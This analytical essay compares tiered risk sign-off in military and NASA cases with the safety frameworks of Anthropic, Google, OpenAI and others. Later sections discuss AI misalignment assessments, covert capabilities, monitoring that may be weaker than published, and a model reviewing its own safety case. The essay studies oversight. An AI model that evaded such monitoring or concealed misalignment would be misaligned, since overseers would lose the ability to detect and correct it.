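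Officials described the same risk to the public in different ways. Bogdan told Congress that the 23 per cent applied only once a pilot ejected, and put the chance of ejecting at one in 200,000, according to Defense News' *Bogdan Denies Excessive Risk to Most F-35 Pilots, But Questions Remain* (2015). The quoted remark does not specify whether this meant flights or hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots* put the chance of a low-speed ejection at one in 100,000 flight hours and said that the service had accepted similar risks with earlier seats.

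These figures are enough to test the rating. For a pilot in the middle group, the Air Force's estimate implies:

- 0.23 × 1/100,000 = 2.3 deaths per million flight hours

That figure is Remote under the optional thresholds that the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center published in 2023, and a Remote chance of death is a Serious risk. But only about 27 per cent of Air Force officers were in this weight range. Averaging over pilots of all weights lowers the figure to about 0.6 per million, which is Improbable, and the risk becomes Medium. The programme was right to rate the risk for the pilots who faced it, because the lower risk to heavier pilots does not protect lighter ones. Averaging would also have removed the need for the users to concur.

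The 23 per cent estimate was uncertain. The programme had not yet tested mannequins weighing between about 136 and 245 pounds, the range that covers most pilots, and it applied its results from the lightest mannequin to weights up to 165 pounds. Some senior officials worried that pilots weighing up to 199 pounds might also be in danger if they wore the newest, heavier helmet.

Bogdan told a congressional hearing that the programme office assessed each of the seat's risks and gave the assessment to the airworthiness authorities, "and they decide" (House Armed Services Committee, 2016). By 2017 those authorities and the programme office disagreed.

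In May 2017 the Air Force lifted the weight limit, after the programme had developed a lighter helmet, a head support and a switch that delays the parachute for light pilots. According to The War Zone's *The U.S. Air Force Only Has One Upgraded Ejection Seat*, the Air Force called the overall danger low in routine conditions, with a medium risk for the lightest pilots in some low-speed ejections.

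Roll Call's *Safety Experts* (2017) revealed an internal report of 1 May, "F-35-A Residual Risk Acceptance", in which the Air Force's Technical Airworthiness Authority rejected the official rating of Low for ejections from an aircraft that is out of control. The authority rated the risk of head and neck injury as Serious for pilots of up to 150 pounds in some of these ejections, because the programme had only tested components and run computer models. It did not want to ground anyone, but it recommended nine to twelve months of further tests, which would cost at least $1 million. The programme office formally refused to concur with the recommendation.

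Lieutenant General John Thompson, who then commanded the Life Cycle Management Center, signed a statement accepting the Serious risk. About two weeks later, another Air Force general expressed confidence at a press conference that pilots were no longer concerned about the seat. The internal process had at least made the service record, over a senior officer's signature, a danger that it played down in public.

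Thompson's decision is hard to judge from the report's headline forecast of 22 casualties in 50 years, which includes minor injuries. One estimate cited by Roll Call put out-of-control ejections at perhaps 2 per cent of the total. If all 22 casualties came from that 2 per cent, the fleet would need at least 1,100 ejections in 50 years, or 22 a year. The Pentagon's inspector general had counted 189 Air Force ejections at ordinary speeds over two decades, or about nine a year from all Air Force aircraft. So either out-of-control ejections are more common than 2 per cent, or the casualty forecast is too high.

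The programme's spokesman argued that the tests were not cost-effective and that the problem was a lack of validated analysis, not an unsafe seat. By the report's figures, at their minimum price, the tests would have cost about $45,000 per predicted casualty, and still only about $450,000 if the forecast was ten times too high. The tests alone would not have protected anyone, and a bad result would have meant paying for another redesign. Even so, recording this comparison would have made the refusal much easier to defend or attack.

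### Which of these decisions could tiers have changed?

An enforced rule on the rank needed to accept a risk could have changed two of the Challenger decisions. Mulloy should not have been able to waive the launch constraint alone, and Reinartz should not have been able to keep Thiokol's objection from Level II. In both cases, people with wider responsibilities had no chance to refuse. NASA already had the rule about constraints but needed a way to enforce it, such as a launch system that would not proceed until Level II had signed each waiver.

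The 1983 waiver is different because NASA headquarters did sign it. The briefing at headquarters on 19 August 1985 is also different, because senior officials were told about the problem. The briefing listed every earlier case of O-ring damage, called the lack of a good second seal in the segment joints "most critical", and recommended that the shuttle keep flying while work on a repair continued. The officials followed that recommendation. The commission concluded that the history they were shown was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

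In the Nimrod case, a more senior signatory who read no more carefully would have signed the same defective document, and a general would probably have had less time than the project team to go through the hazard log. A second party with the expertise to check the log and the power to withhold agreement might have helped, but QinetiQ, which had the expertise, did not use it.

Thompson was senior enough to accept the F-35 risk and had the critics' assessment in writing. If the decision was wrong, it was because Thompson misjudged the tests or the estimates were poor, and sending the decision to a higher tier would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

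### How NASA and the UK military divide the decision now

At NASA, the responsible manager can now accept a risk only if an independent technical authority agrees and the people exposed to the risk consent. The technical authority has its own chain of command, so an engineer who can block a launch does not report to the manager who needs it to go ahead.

In the Challenger case, the people closest to the second and third of these roles knew too little to object. Milton Silveira, then NASA's chief engineer, told the commission that if the loss of the backup seal had come up in 1982, he would have insisted on starting a design change at once. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". If their agreement had been required, someone would at least have had to tell them. Consent is a limited safeguard, because an astronaut who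 has trained for years for one flight is under pressure to agree. It also depends on the quality of the briefing, and in 1986 the obvious document to brief them with would have been the one-page chart.

After the Nimrod inquiry, the UK military introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally responsible for risks to life in the activities they oversee. A duty holder who cannot reduce such a risk enough must refer it to a more senior one. This rule covers, for example, a commander who has no budget to repair a leaking aircraft. Referral therefore depends partly on what the officer can do about the risk, whereas in the American tiers it depends only on the risk's rating.

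The duty also makes it harder to treat a signed document as the end of the matter, because the officer remains answerable for the danger itself. But the duty still relies on the officer knowing about the danger. A duty holder who had trusted the Nimrod safety case would have had no reason to refer H73 to anyone.

### What accident inquiries leave out

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so investigators look most closely at acceptances that ended badly. NASA may have had many sound waivers signed by people who were just as busy and had charts just as short, so we cannot tell from the Challenger record how often that process worked. The F-35 decision came to light without an accident, but officials are more likely to leak a decision they dispute than one they agree with.

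Good outcomes are also poor evidence that accepting a risk was sound. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged managers to lower their standards for the next flight. Suppose, for illustration, that every shuttle launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. There would still be about a 38 per cent chance of 24 successful launches in a row, and about a 78 per cent chance that all six flights with waived constraints would succeed.

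A fairer test of tiered sign-off would start with a random sample of acceptances, chosen regardless of what happened afterwards. Researchers could check whether the right person signed, how often senior signatories refused or added conditions, and whether the evidence the signatories saw matched what the engineers knew. They would also need to compare accident rates between similar organisations with and without tiers, which could take decades for rare disasters.

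## Do frontier AI developers require a more senior signature for a more severe risk?

Mostly they don't. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask for stronger safeguards or better evidence as a model becomes more dangerous, but none has published a rule that requires a more senior person to sign for a more severe risk. Anthropic comes closest, but it decides who must sign by the kind of argument it makes for going ahead rather than by the severity of the risk. In 2025, Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases models, did publish approval tiers similar to the military's.

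Each company sets out its rules in a safety framework, a public policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April and covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. It intends to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

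| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Who else must concur? | Normally nobody. In one case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody named | Nobody. The Safety Advisory Group only recommends |
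| Who is told, or may review the decision? | The board and the Trust, promptly after approval | Not stated | A committee of the board may review it, and the board may reverse it |
| What moves the decision upward? | Heavy reliance on marginal risk analysis | "Escalation procedures", with no published triggers | No set trigger. The board may step in |

The concurrence row is the emptiest. In the US military, users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. None of the three AI frameworks ordinarily requires agreement from anyone outside management, and none gives a vote to a representative of the people who would be harmed.

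### How a decision moves upward at Anthropic

Anthropic accepts risk mainly through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released and some it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, the report estimates the risk that remains after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead.

Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release.

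The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, receive the decision afterwards, together with the report and the internal criticism. The policy gives them no vote at that stage. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive under its general powers, but that is a much more drastic step than declining to sign.

Requiring two people to approve is a safeguard if either can refuse. On a plain reading of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a report that the chief executive wants. But it does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints the officer. It also does not give the officer a separate chain of command like the one NASA gives its technical authority.

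A decision to move forward needs higher-level approval in one case, when marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in it. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a developer's own systems add little to the risks that other developers' systems already pose.

To see what this trigger picks out, suppose that Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small team make a known biological weapon. The company could defend a release in at least three ways:

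| Argument for the release | Remaining risk | Who must approve the report |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring have made misuse very unlikely | Low | Chief executive and officer |
| Misuse is still fairly likely, but the benefits to medicine are worth it | High | Chief executive and officer |
| Misuse is still fairly likely, but rivals already sell equally capable models with weaker filters | High | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust |

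The second and third arguments concern the same model and the same risk, but only the third goes to the board for approval, so severity alone does not determine who decides. The two are somewhat related, because a company with a low-risk model has little need to cite its rivals, and the policy calls for a fuller analysis of competitors only when the risk from such systems across the industry is high. In practice, the board will probably be asked to approve some severe risks but not others.

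Anthropic has a good reason to single out this argument, which is that every developer can use it at once. Imagine five developers whose models each carry an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is:

- 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.48 per cent with all five
- 1 − 0.995⁴ = 1.99 per cent if one of them withdraws

Each of the five developers can truthfully say that about 80 per cent of the danger would remain without its own contribution. All five can then go ahead, creating a combined risk that perhaps none of them would have been willing to impose alone. The same problem arose when forty managers each accepted the small risk from one metal press. Someone with a wider view than the person running the project should review such an argument, and the board and the Trust are the obvious candidates.

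Whether the board must approve depends heavily on the words "major role", which the policy does not define. If marginal risk is only part of the justification, the report must discuss competitors, the benefits of continuing and the company's efforts to raise public awareness, but the board need not approve it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so can decide whether board approval is required. The officer is also one of the two people who would have sole control of the decision without that requirement.

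This gives the officer and the chief executive a reason to base their case on something other than rivals. It might push them to reduce the risk itself, which would be healthy, but it could also lead them to overstate the benefits. Colleagues might notice if they do, because at least 200 employees receive the complete report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to someone other than the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on the breach reports.

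Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable one between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy lists approval steps only for Risk Reports, not for these interim analyses. The officer's duties do include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. It is also unclear whether a release that relied mainly on marginal risk would need the board's approval before the next report.

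Under the ordinary procedure, Anthropic's executives can accept a catastrophic risk without the board's agreement, but they need it to change how the company accepts such risks. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

### What changes at Google's higher threshold

Google sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model reaches a tracked capability level when, without mitigations, it could contribute to significant harm, and a critical capability level when the harm could be severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked level covers help that creates a material risk of an attack with "significant but not severe harm". The framework doesn't define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a dollar amount, so the boundary between the levels is a matter of judgement.

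Under Google's framework, a model below both levels counts as acceptable without a further decision. Once a model reaches either level, Google may not release it until the "appropriate governance function" has determined that the residual risk is acceptable. The same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating the development of new models, if the danger comes from the model's skill at AI research or from its own misaligned behaviour.

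At a critical level, Google's staff must also write a safety case arguing that the mitigations are sufficient. The governance function reviews it along with the assessment of residual risk. Google describes who decides in the same way at both levels. It therefore requires more evidence for a more severe risk but does not say that the signatory changes.

The "appropriate" function could differ by risk level, perhaps a committee of managers for a tracked level and a group of top executives for a critical one. In a post about the framework's previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) described critical levels as identifying the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance". That could mean a more senior decision-maker, but it could equally mean a longer review by the same people. The framework adds only that responsibilities exist "across all levels of the organization" and that legal, compliance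 and safety reviews have escalation procedures.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an account of its responsible AI work from two months earlier, is more specific about the bodies involved. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. This forum may well be all or part of the governance function that the framework refers to, but Google does not connect the two. The connection matters because, as with the metal press, a forum could approve a release without accepting the remaining risk.

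The same report describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council offers "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. It is the most senior body described, but has no stated power to accept or refuse the risk from a particular model.

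Google's framework used to be more specific. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. It did not rank these bodies or match them to levels of risk, but outsiders could tell from it where to direct a question after an accident, which they cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate governance function".

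Google's criteria for accepting a risk have become slightly firmer. The September version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced them with the words "for example", so a model could presumably have passed on other grounds. Version 3.1 drops those words, but it still lets Google accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it "otherwise" considers that level adequate.

Google also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. When Google's staff judge the remaining risk of misuse, they may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If it is, they may conclude that releasing their own model adds little danger, and lower the assessed risk. Google's framework requires no additional approval for this argument, whereas Anthropic can require two more bodies to approve a similar one.

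### High and Critical capability at OpenAI

OpenAI is clearer than Google about who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews a model's tests and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decisions, which under the framework include whether to release the model and "accepting any residual risks".

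OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members and chair, generally for a year at a time, and may decide without the group's participation. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Its members are in the position of the safety engineer at the metal press, although their written recommendations can still have influence. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and an employee may ask for a summary, so there would probably be an internal record if leaders overruled the group.

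OpenAI's framework sets no minimum rank for the person the chief executive designates, and it does not require the chief executive to decide personally on the most dangerous models. The chief executive may therefore delegate both the decision and the signature, which NIST reserves for the authorizing official, and might never sign.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This gives the board more power than if it were only notified, but less than if its concurrence were required, because a model may be released before the board acts. The board could then make OpenAI withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not undo an attack that someone had already carried out with it.

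OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, which could cause millions of deaths according to the framework. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

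A halt is a much stricter response than a change of signatory. But once the company has specified the safeguards, the same person decides whether they are good enough for both thresholds, and accepting a risk that could kill millions of people requires no more approvals than accepting one that could kill thousands.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 and described the Preparedness Framework as still the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework sorts most of its risks into three tiers by what a model can do, but no tier has its own signatory. In cybersecurity, for instance, a Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

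The newer framework also covers smaller disasters. It includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework refers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a release. So, as far as the published rules show, the chief executive or a designee accepts risks across this range. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a separate oversight role for the purposes of EU law, whatever the tier.

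For each acceptance, OpenAI's framework requires staff to document why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. These conditions resemble the review triggers in a good acceptance record. The framework does not require staff to record the name or post of whoever accepted the risks.

The Critical threshold had its first real use in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a model called Astra. It responded with stricter isolation, more monitoring and a pause in work that did not meet the new standard. The company confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026). None of these announcements mentions a different or more senior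 decision-maker.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules do give some authority to people much lower in the company. If the system raises its highest alert during training or testing, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is sensible, since wrongly stopping usually does less harm than wrongly continuing, and there may be no time to find the chief executive. A developer that requires a more senior signature to accept a more severe risk need not require one to stop an activity.

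The quality of the evidence that reaches the most senior signatory is harder to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Disbanding the team would not change who accepts a risk, because the framework never gave the team that power. But a chief executive with fewer specialists would be relying on weaker evidence when signing.

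### What does rise with the risk

Much of the tiering in these frameworks concerns evidence, safeguards and outside review:

| As the risk rises | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A recommendation, for the whole industry, of a stronger case that even well-resourced attackers would fail | A safety case at a critical level | A report on safeguards once a model reaches High |
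| Safeguards | Plans for protection against more kinds of misuse, then closer monitoring of AI development | Higher recommended security, up to the strictest level for a model that can automate AI research | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| External review | Required for a highly capable model if the public report leaves out too much | Where Google considers it appropriate | Where OpenAI considers it warranted and it is available |
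| Signature | Higher only if marginal risk analysis plays a major role | No change stated | No change |

These measures serve different purposes, and none can replace another. Better evidence helps the signatory judge the risk, and safeguards reduce it. An outside reviewer may see something that the staff have missed or preferred not to see. A more senior signature, or a second one, changes who can refuse to accept the risk. A company could have very good evidence, safeguards and outside review and still leave the decision to one person who badly wants to launch.

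Frontier AI developers, like American banks, respond to a riskier model mainly with deeper review, whereas the US military requires a more senior signature for a more severe risk. Deeper review is a good way to determine whether a model is dangerous, but it is less suited to deciding whether the public should bear the danger, which depends on values and interests as much as on the model.

Of the three, Anthropic's rule on external review comes closest to a trigger based on severity. The company must obtain at least one full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

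The outside reviewer cannot block the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since the board and the Trust normally see a report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, the comments may arrive weeks after the decision. For now, the reviewer mainly influences the next decision, or public opinion about this one. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

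OpenAI's rules on outside testing give the company more discretion. OpenAI works with third parties to test a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such help is "available and feasible". It may also ask outsiders to attack its safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group chooses whether to ask experts for advice.

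OpenAI sets conditions on the use of marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions cover the substance of the decision and its disclosure, while Anthropic's additional rule covers who approves. A careful company could adopt both kinds of rule, because a board may approve a bad argument and a chief executive may decide alone that the conditions have been met.

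### Nvidia and other developers

Nvidia's public risk-assessment document from 2025 required higher levels of approval for riskier models. It rated models on a five-point scale that took account of their capabilities, use and autonomy. At the lower levels, engineers documented the results. At the fourth level, the leader of a business unit had to approve a detailed risk assessment, and at the fifth, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, had to approve it.

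That arrangement resembles the US military's, except that Nvidia sent its highest risks to an independent committee outside the business unit that wanted the release, whereas the military sends them to a more senior executive. Such a committee has less reason to favour a launch than the unit's leader has, although independence within a company is always a matter of degree. In both systems, much depends on who sets the risk rating.

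Amazon's 2025 framework had a single step of this kind. If a model exceeded a critical capability threshold, the evaluators reported it to senior leaders, who had to approve the mitigations and then consider the results in deciding whether to release. Microsoft's 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, who could delegate it, as under OpenAI's rule.

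Two other frameworks, from Meta and xAI, focused on matters other than the signer's rank. Meta's 2025 framework set an action for each level of risk. The company could release a model at moderate risk, would withhold it at high risk, and would stop development at critical risk. In its framework, xAI planned to assign an owner to each main kind of risk, which divides responsibility by subject but does not specify who accepts a larger risk. All of these texts date from 2025, and the companies may have replaced them since.

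### Does every release already go to the top?

The larger developers could reply that their frameworks deal only with the most capable models and the worst harms, so every decision under them is already important enough for the chief executive. The military needs tiers because it has thousands of hazards, ranging from minor injuries to lost aircraft. An AI company has a handful of major releases a year, and if the most senior executive signs for all of them, a rule for sending the larger risks upward would have no effect.

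This argument has some merit because the frameworks leave lesser harms to other policies, so a company may simply send ordinary risks to ordinary managers and catastrophic ones to the top. A fixed signatory also removes the temptation to underrate a risk, because a lower rating doesn't make the signature easier to get, as it could with the aircraft fuel valve.

But the published rules only partly support the reply. Anthropic's chief executive must approve every Risk Report, though the policy doesn't clearly require that approval for a release between reports. OpenAI allows a designee of any rank to make the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's governance function includes the head of the company, the head of the laboratory or neither.

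The reply also depends on the assumption that nobody ranks above the chief executive, but the board does. A chief executive also has strong reasons to favour a release that will bring in revenue or keep the company ahead of its rivals. These frameworks most conspicuously lack a tier above the chief executive, or someone alongside the chief executive whose refusal counts, like the military's user representative.

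Anthropic's policy already requires the board and the Trust, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve a decision that a rival's weak safeguards excuse a high risk. If the board and the Trust are competent to judge that, they should also be competent to judge whether medical benefits excuse such a risk. It is hard to see why a decision based on medical benefits should need fewer approvals when the same number of people could die.

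A company might object that directors meet too rarely and know too little to approve releases, and would simply endorse whatever management recommended, much as NASA headquarters signed the 1983 shuttle waiver. This objection is serious if board approval is routine, but weaker if it is limited to the few models at a company's highest threshold, because directors would then have time to read the evidence and a reason to ask for more.

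The companies may also have unpublished internal rules. Google's mention of escalation procedures strongly suggests that Google has them, and a large company would normally have some rule about which decisions must go to the board. The lack of tiers in the public frameworks is therefore good evidence of what the companies have promised, but weaker evidence of what they do.

Unpublished rules are a poor substitute for published ones. A company can change an unpublished rule the week before a launch without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot show that it broke one. Anthropic publishes a list of the changes in each version of its policy and, roughly once a year, commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the main procedures. That review covers the commitments in the policy, so if Anthropic has a private rule about when a risk must go to the board, the reviewers would have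 no duty to check whether it was followed.

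## What do developers' published risk decisions record?

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to the acceptance record described earlier, because they state how much risk the company thinks remains and why it is going ahead. Outsiders learn much less about who objected and when an acceptance ends. OpenAI and Google mostly publish documents about single models, organised around whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

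### What a Risk Report must contain

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, its term for residual risk. "Absolute" means that the company must acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. It must then assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and set out its plans for monitoring and reducing it.

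In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from the previous report's description. It must discuss whether its decisions to start using a model internally between reports still look reasonable. This goes further than the change history in an ordinary acceptance record, because the company has to judge its earlier decisions as well as list them.

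The first report, which Anthropic published in February 2026, has separate sections for weighing risks against benefits and for reviewing past decisions. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It deals with misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

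The misalignment section sets out its argument as eight claims, which makes it easier to see what the rating depends on. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. The sixth is that if a model did have such misalignment, a catastrophe is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall rating of "low" therefore depends heavily on the first and third claims, because Anthropic does not put much confidence in mitigation.

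That rating had been "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated the new rating and attributed it to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A company that raises its own published risk rating is using the record properly. The new rating did not change who had to sign, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report at either rating.

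The August report also covers Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than anything Anthropic sells. Anthropic does not plan to release it but still needs to accept its risks. Under the policy, misalignment is for now mainly a danger inside AI companies, where a model that staff rely on could influence how they train and test its successors.

The look-back's most awkward disclosure was that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on itself. The figure counts all the contractors' exchanges, most of which probably had nothing to do with biology. But the people who approved the February report apparently relied on a safeguard that was missing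 from part of the company's operations. A separate entry for verified mitigations is meant to prevent that failure. Outsiders know about it only because the policy requires Anthropic to report on its own past decisions.

### Anthropic's record, field by field

The ratings below cover Anthropic's policy and its published risk documents of 2026 together, because some fields are in one and some in another.

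| Field | Rating | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk | Partial | The policy names two posts that approve every Risk Report. It names no post for deciding that a model or the company has crossed a threshold |
| Residual risk after mitigation | Present | A rating for each threat, such as "low" for misalignment |
| Uncertainty | Partial | Four stated ways in which the misalignment analysis could be wrong, but a firmer public statement about AI research than the private one |
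| Reasons for taking the risk | Present | A section in the February report on whether benefits justify the risks |
| Dissent | Partial | A review of the misalignment analysis by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and some outside reviews. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish its staff's criticism |
| Conditions | Partial | A promise to keep safeguards as described or to report the changes |
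| Expiry | Absent | A new report every three to six months, but no date on which an acceptance lapses |
| Review of earlier decisions | Present | The revised verdict on the bioweapon filters |

"Present" means only that the field has an entry, which may still be wrong or vague. An entry of "low", for example, gives a reader who disagrees nothing to recalculate. The invented record for Larch 3 instead gave a yearly probability with a range, so a critic could recalculate it and show that the release might fail the company's own criterion. But nobody has decades of accident data on misaligned AI systems, and a precise figure could overstate how much anyone knows.

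The entry for dissent is unusual because the reviewer, Claude, is a version of the product under review. Claude may notice gaps that tired colleagues miss. But if the model were misaligned, its opinion of the analysis would be among the least reliable evidence in the document. It also cannot resign or speak to a journalist. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive comments from human staff with the report, so a record of internal disagreement should exist. Anthropic decides whether to publish any of it.

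The condition is weaker than the ones in a good acceptance record. At the invented company, sales of Larch stopped if Ruth Calder's team opened a second account. If Anthropic drops a safeguard, it must report the change, generally in the next Risk Report, and make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. By the time it reports the change, the model may have run for months without the protection that justified accepting its risk.

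In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also included a section on observations that could change the assessment, which is close to a list of review triggers. An acceptance record would go further: if any of those observations occurred, the acceptance would end until someone signed again.

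### OpenAI and Google

In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. In the earlier system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, the company wrote that "we" had decided to treat the model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. That sentence records the decision and a reason, but not whether the chief executive, a designee or the Safety Advisory Group made the choice.

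The internal document in which OpenAI's staff must justify the remaining risks would be the counterpart of an acceptance record. The system card is a public account of the testing and safeguards, and it can be a good one without stating whether OpenAI accepted those risks.

Google's reports on individual models may contain no risk acceptance at all. Its November 2025 frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Google's current framework requires no further decision on a model below both its levels, so there is no acceptance to record and no signatory to name. Whoever finds that a model is below those levels has in effect accepted the risk, but a record that gave only the test results would not identify that person.

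### METR's October review

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined the August report in two stages, the first of which covered misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

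It is as if an inspector agreed that the metal press was safe enough because its motor was too weak to crush a hand, while doubting that anyone had shown the guard to work. That conclusion would hold only until somebody fitted a stronger motor. AI developers release more capable models several times a year, so an acceptance that depends on a model's weakness should end when a more capable model arrives. Anthropic's policy partly provides for this by requiring a new published analysis for a significantly more capable model, but it does not provide for the old acceptance to lapse.

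The reviewers' terms also make their agreement weaker evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed wording, clarified points and improved a method after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the client can veto publication may write more cautiously from the start. The policy's rules for a full external review would not allow such a veto, because they bar reviewers only from disclosing confidential information. METR agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for outside evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

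The policy had not required Anthropic to commission a full review of this report. The company had not then concluded that any model crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that the Trust, which can also demand a review, had not done so.

### How the August report understated the speed of AI research

The second stage concerned how much Anthropic's models speed up the development of their successors. METR had far more access this time, including to a private version of the Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI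 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

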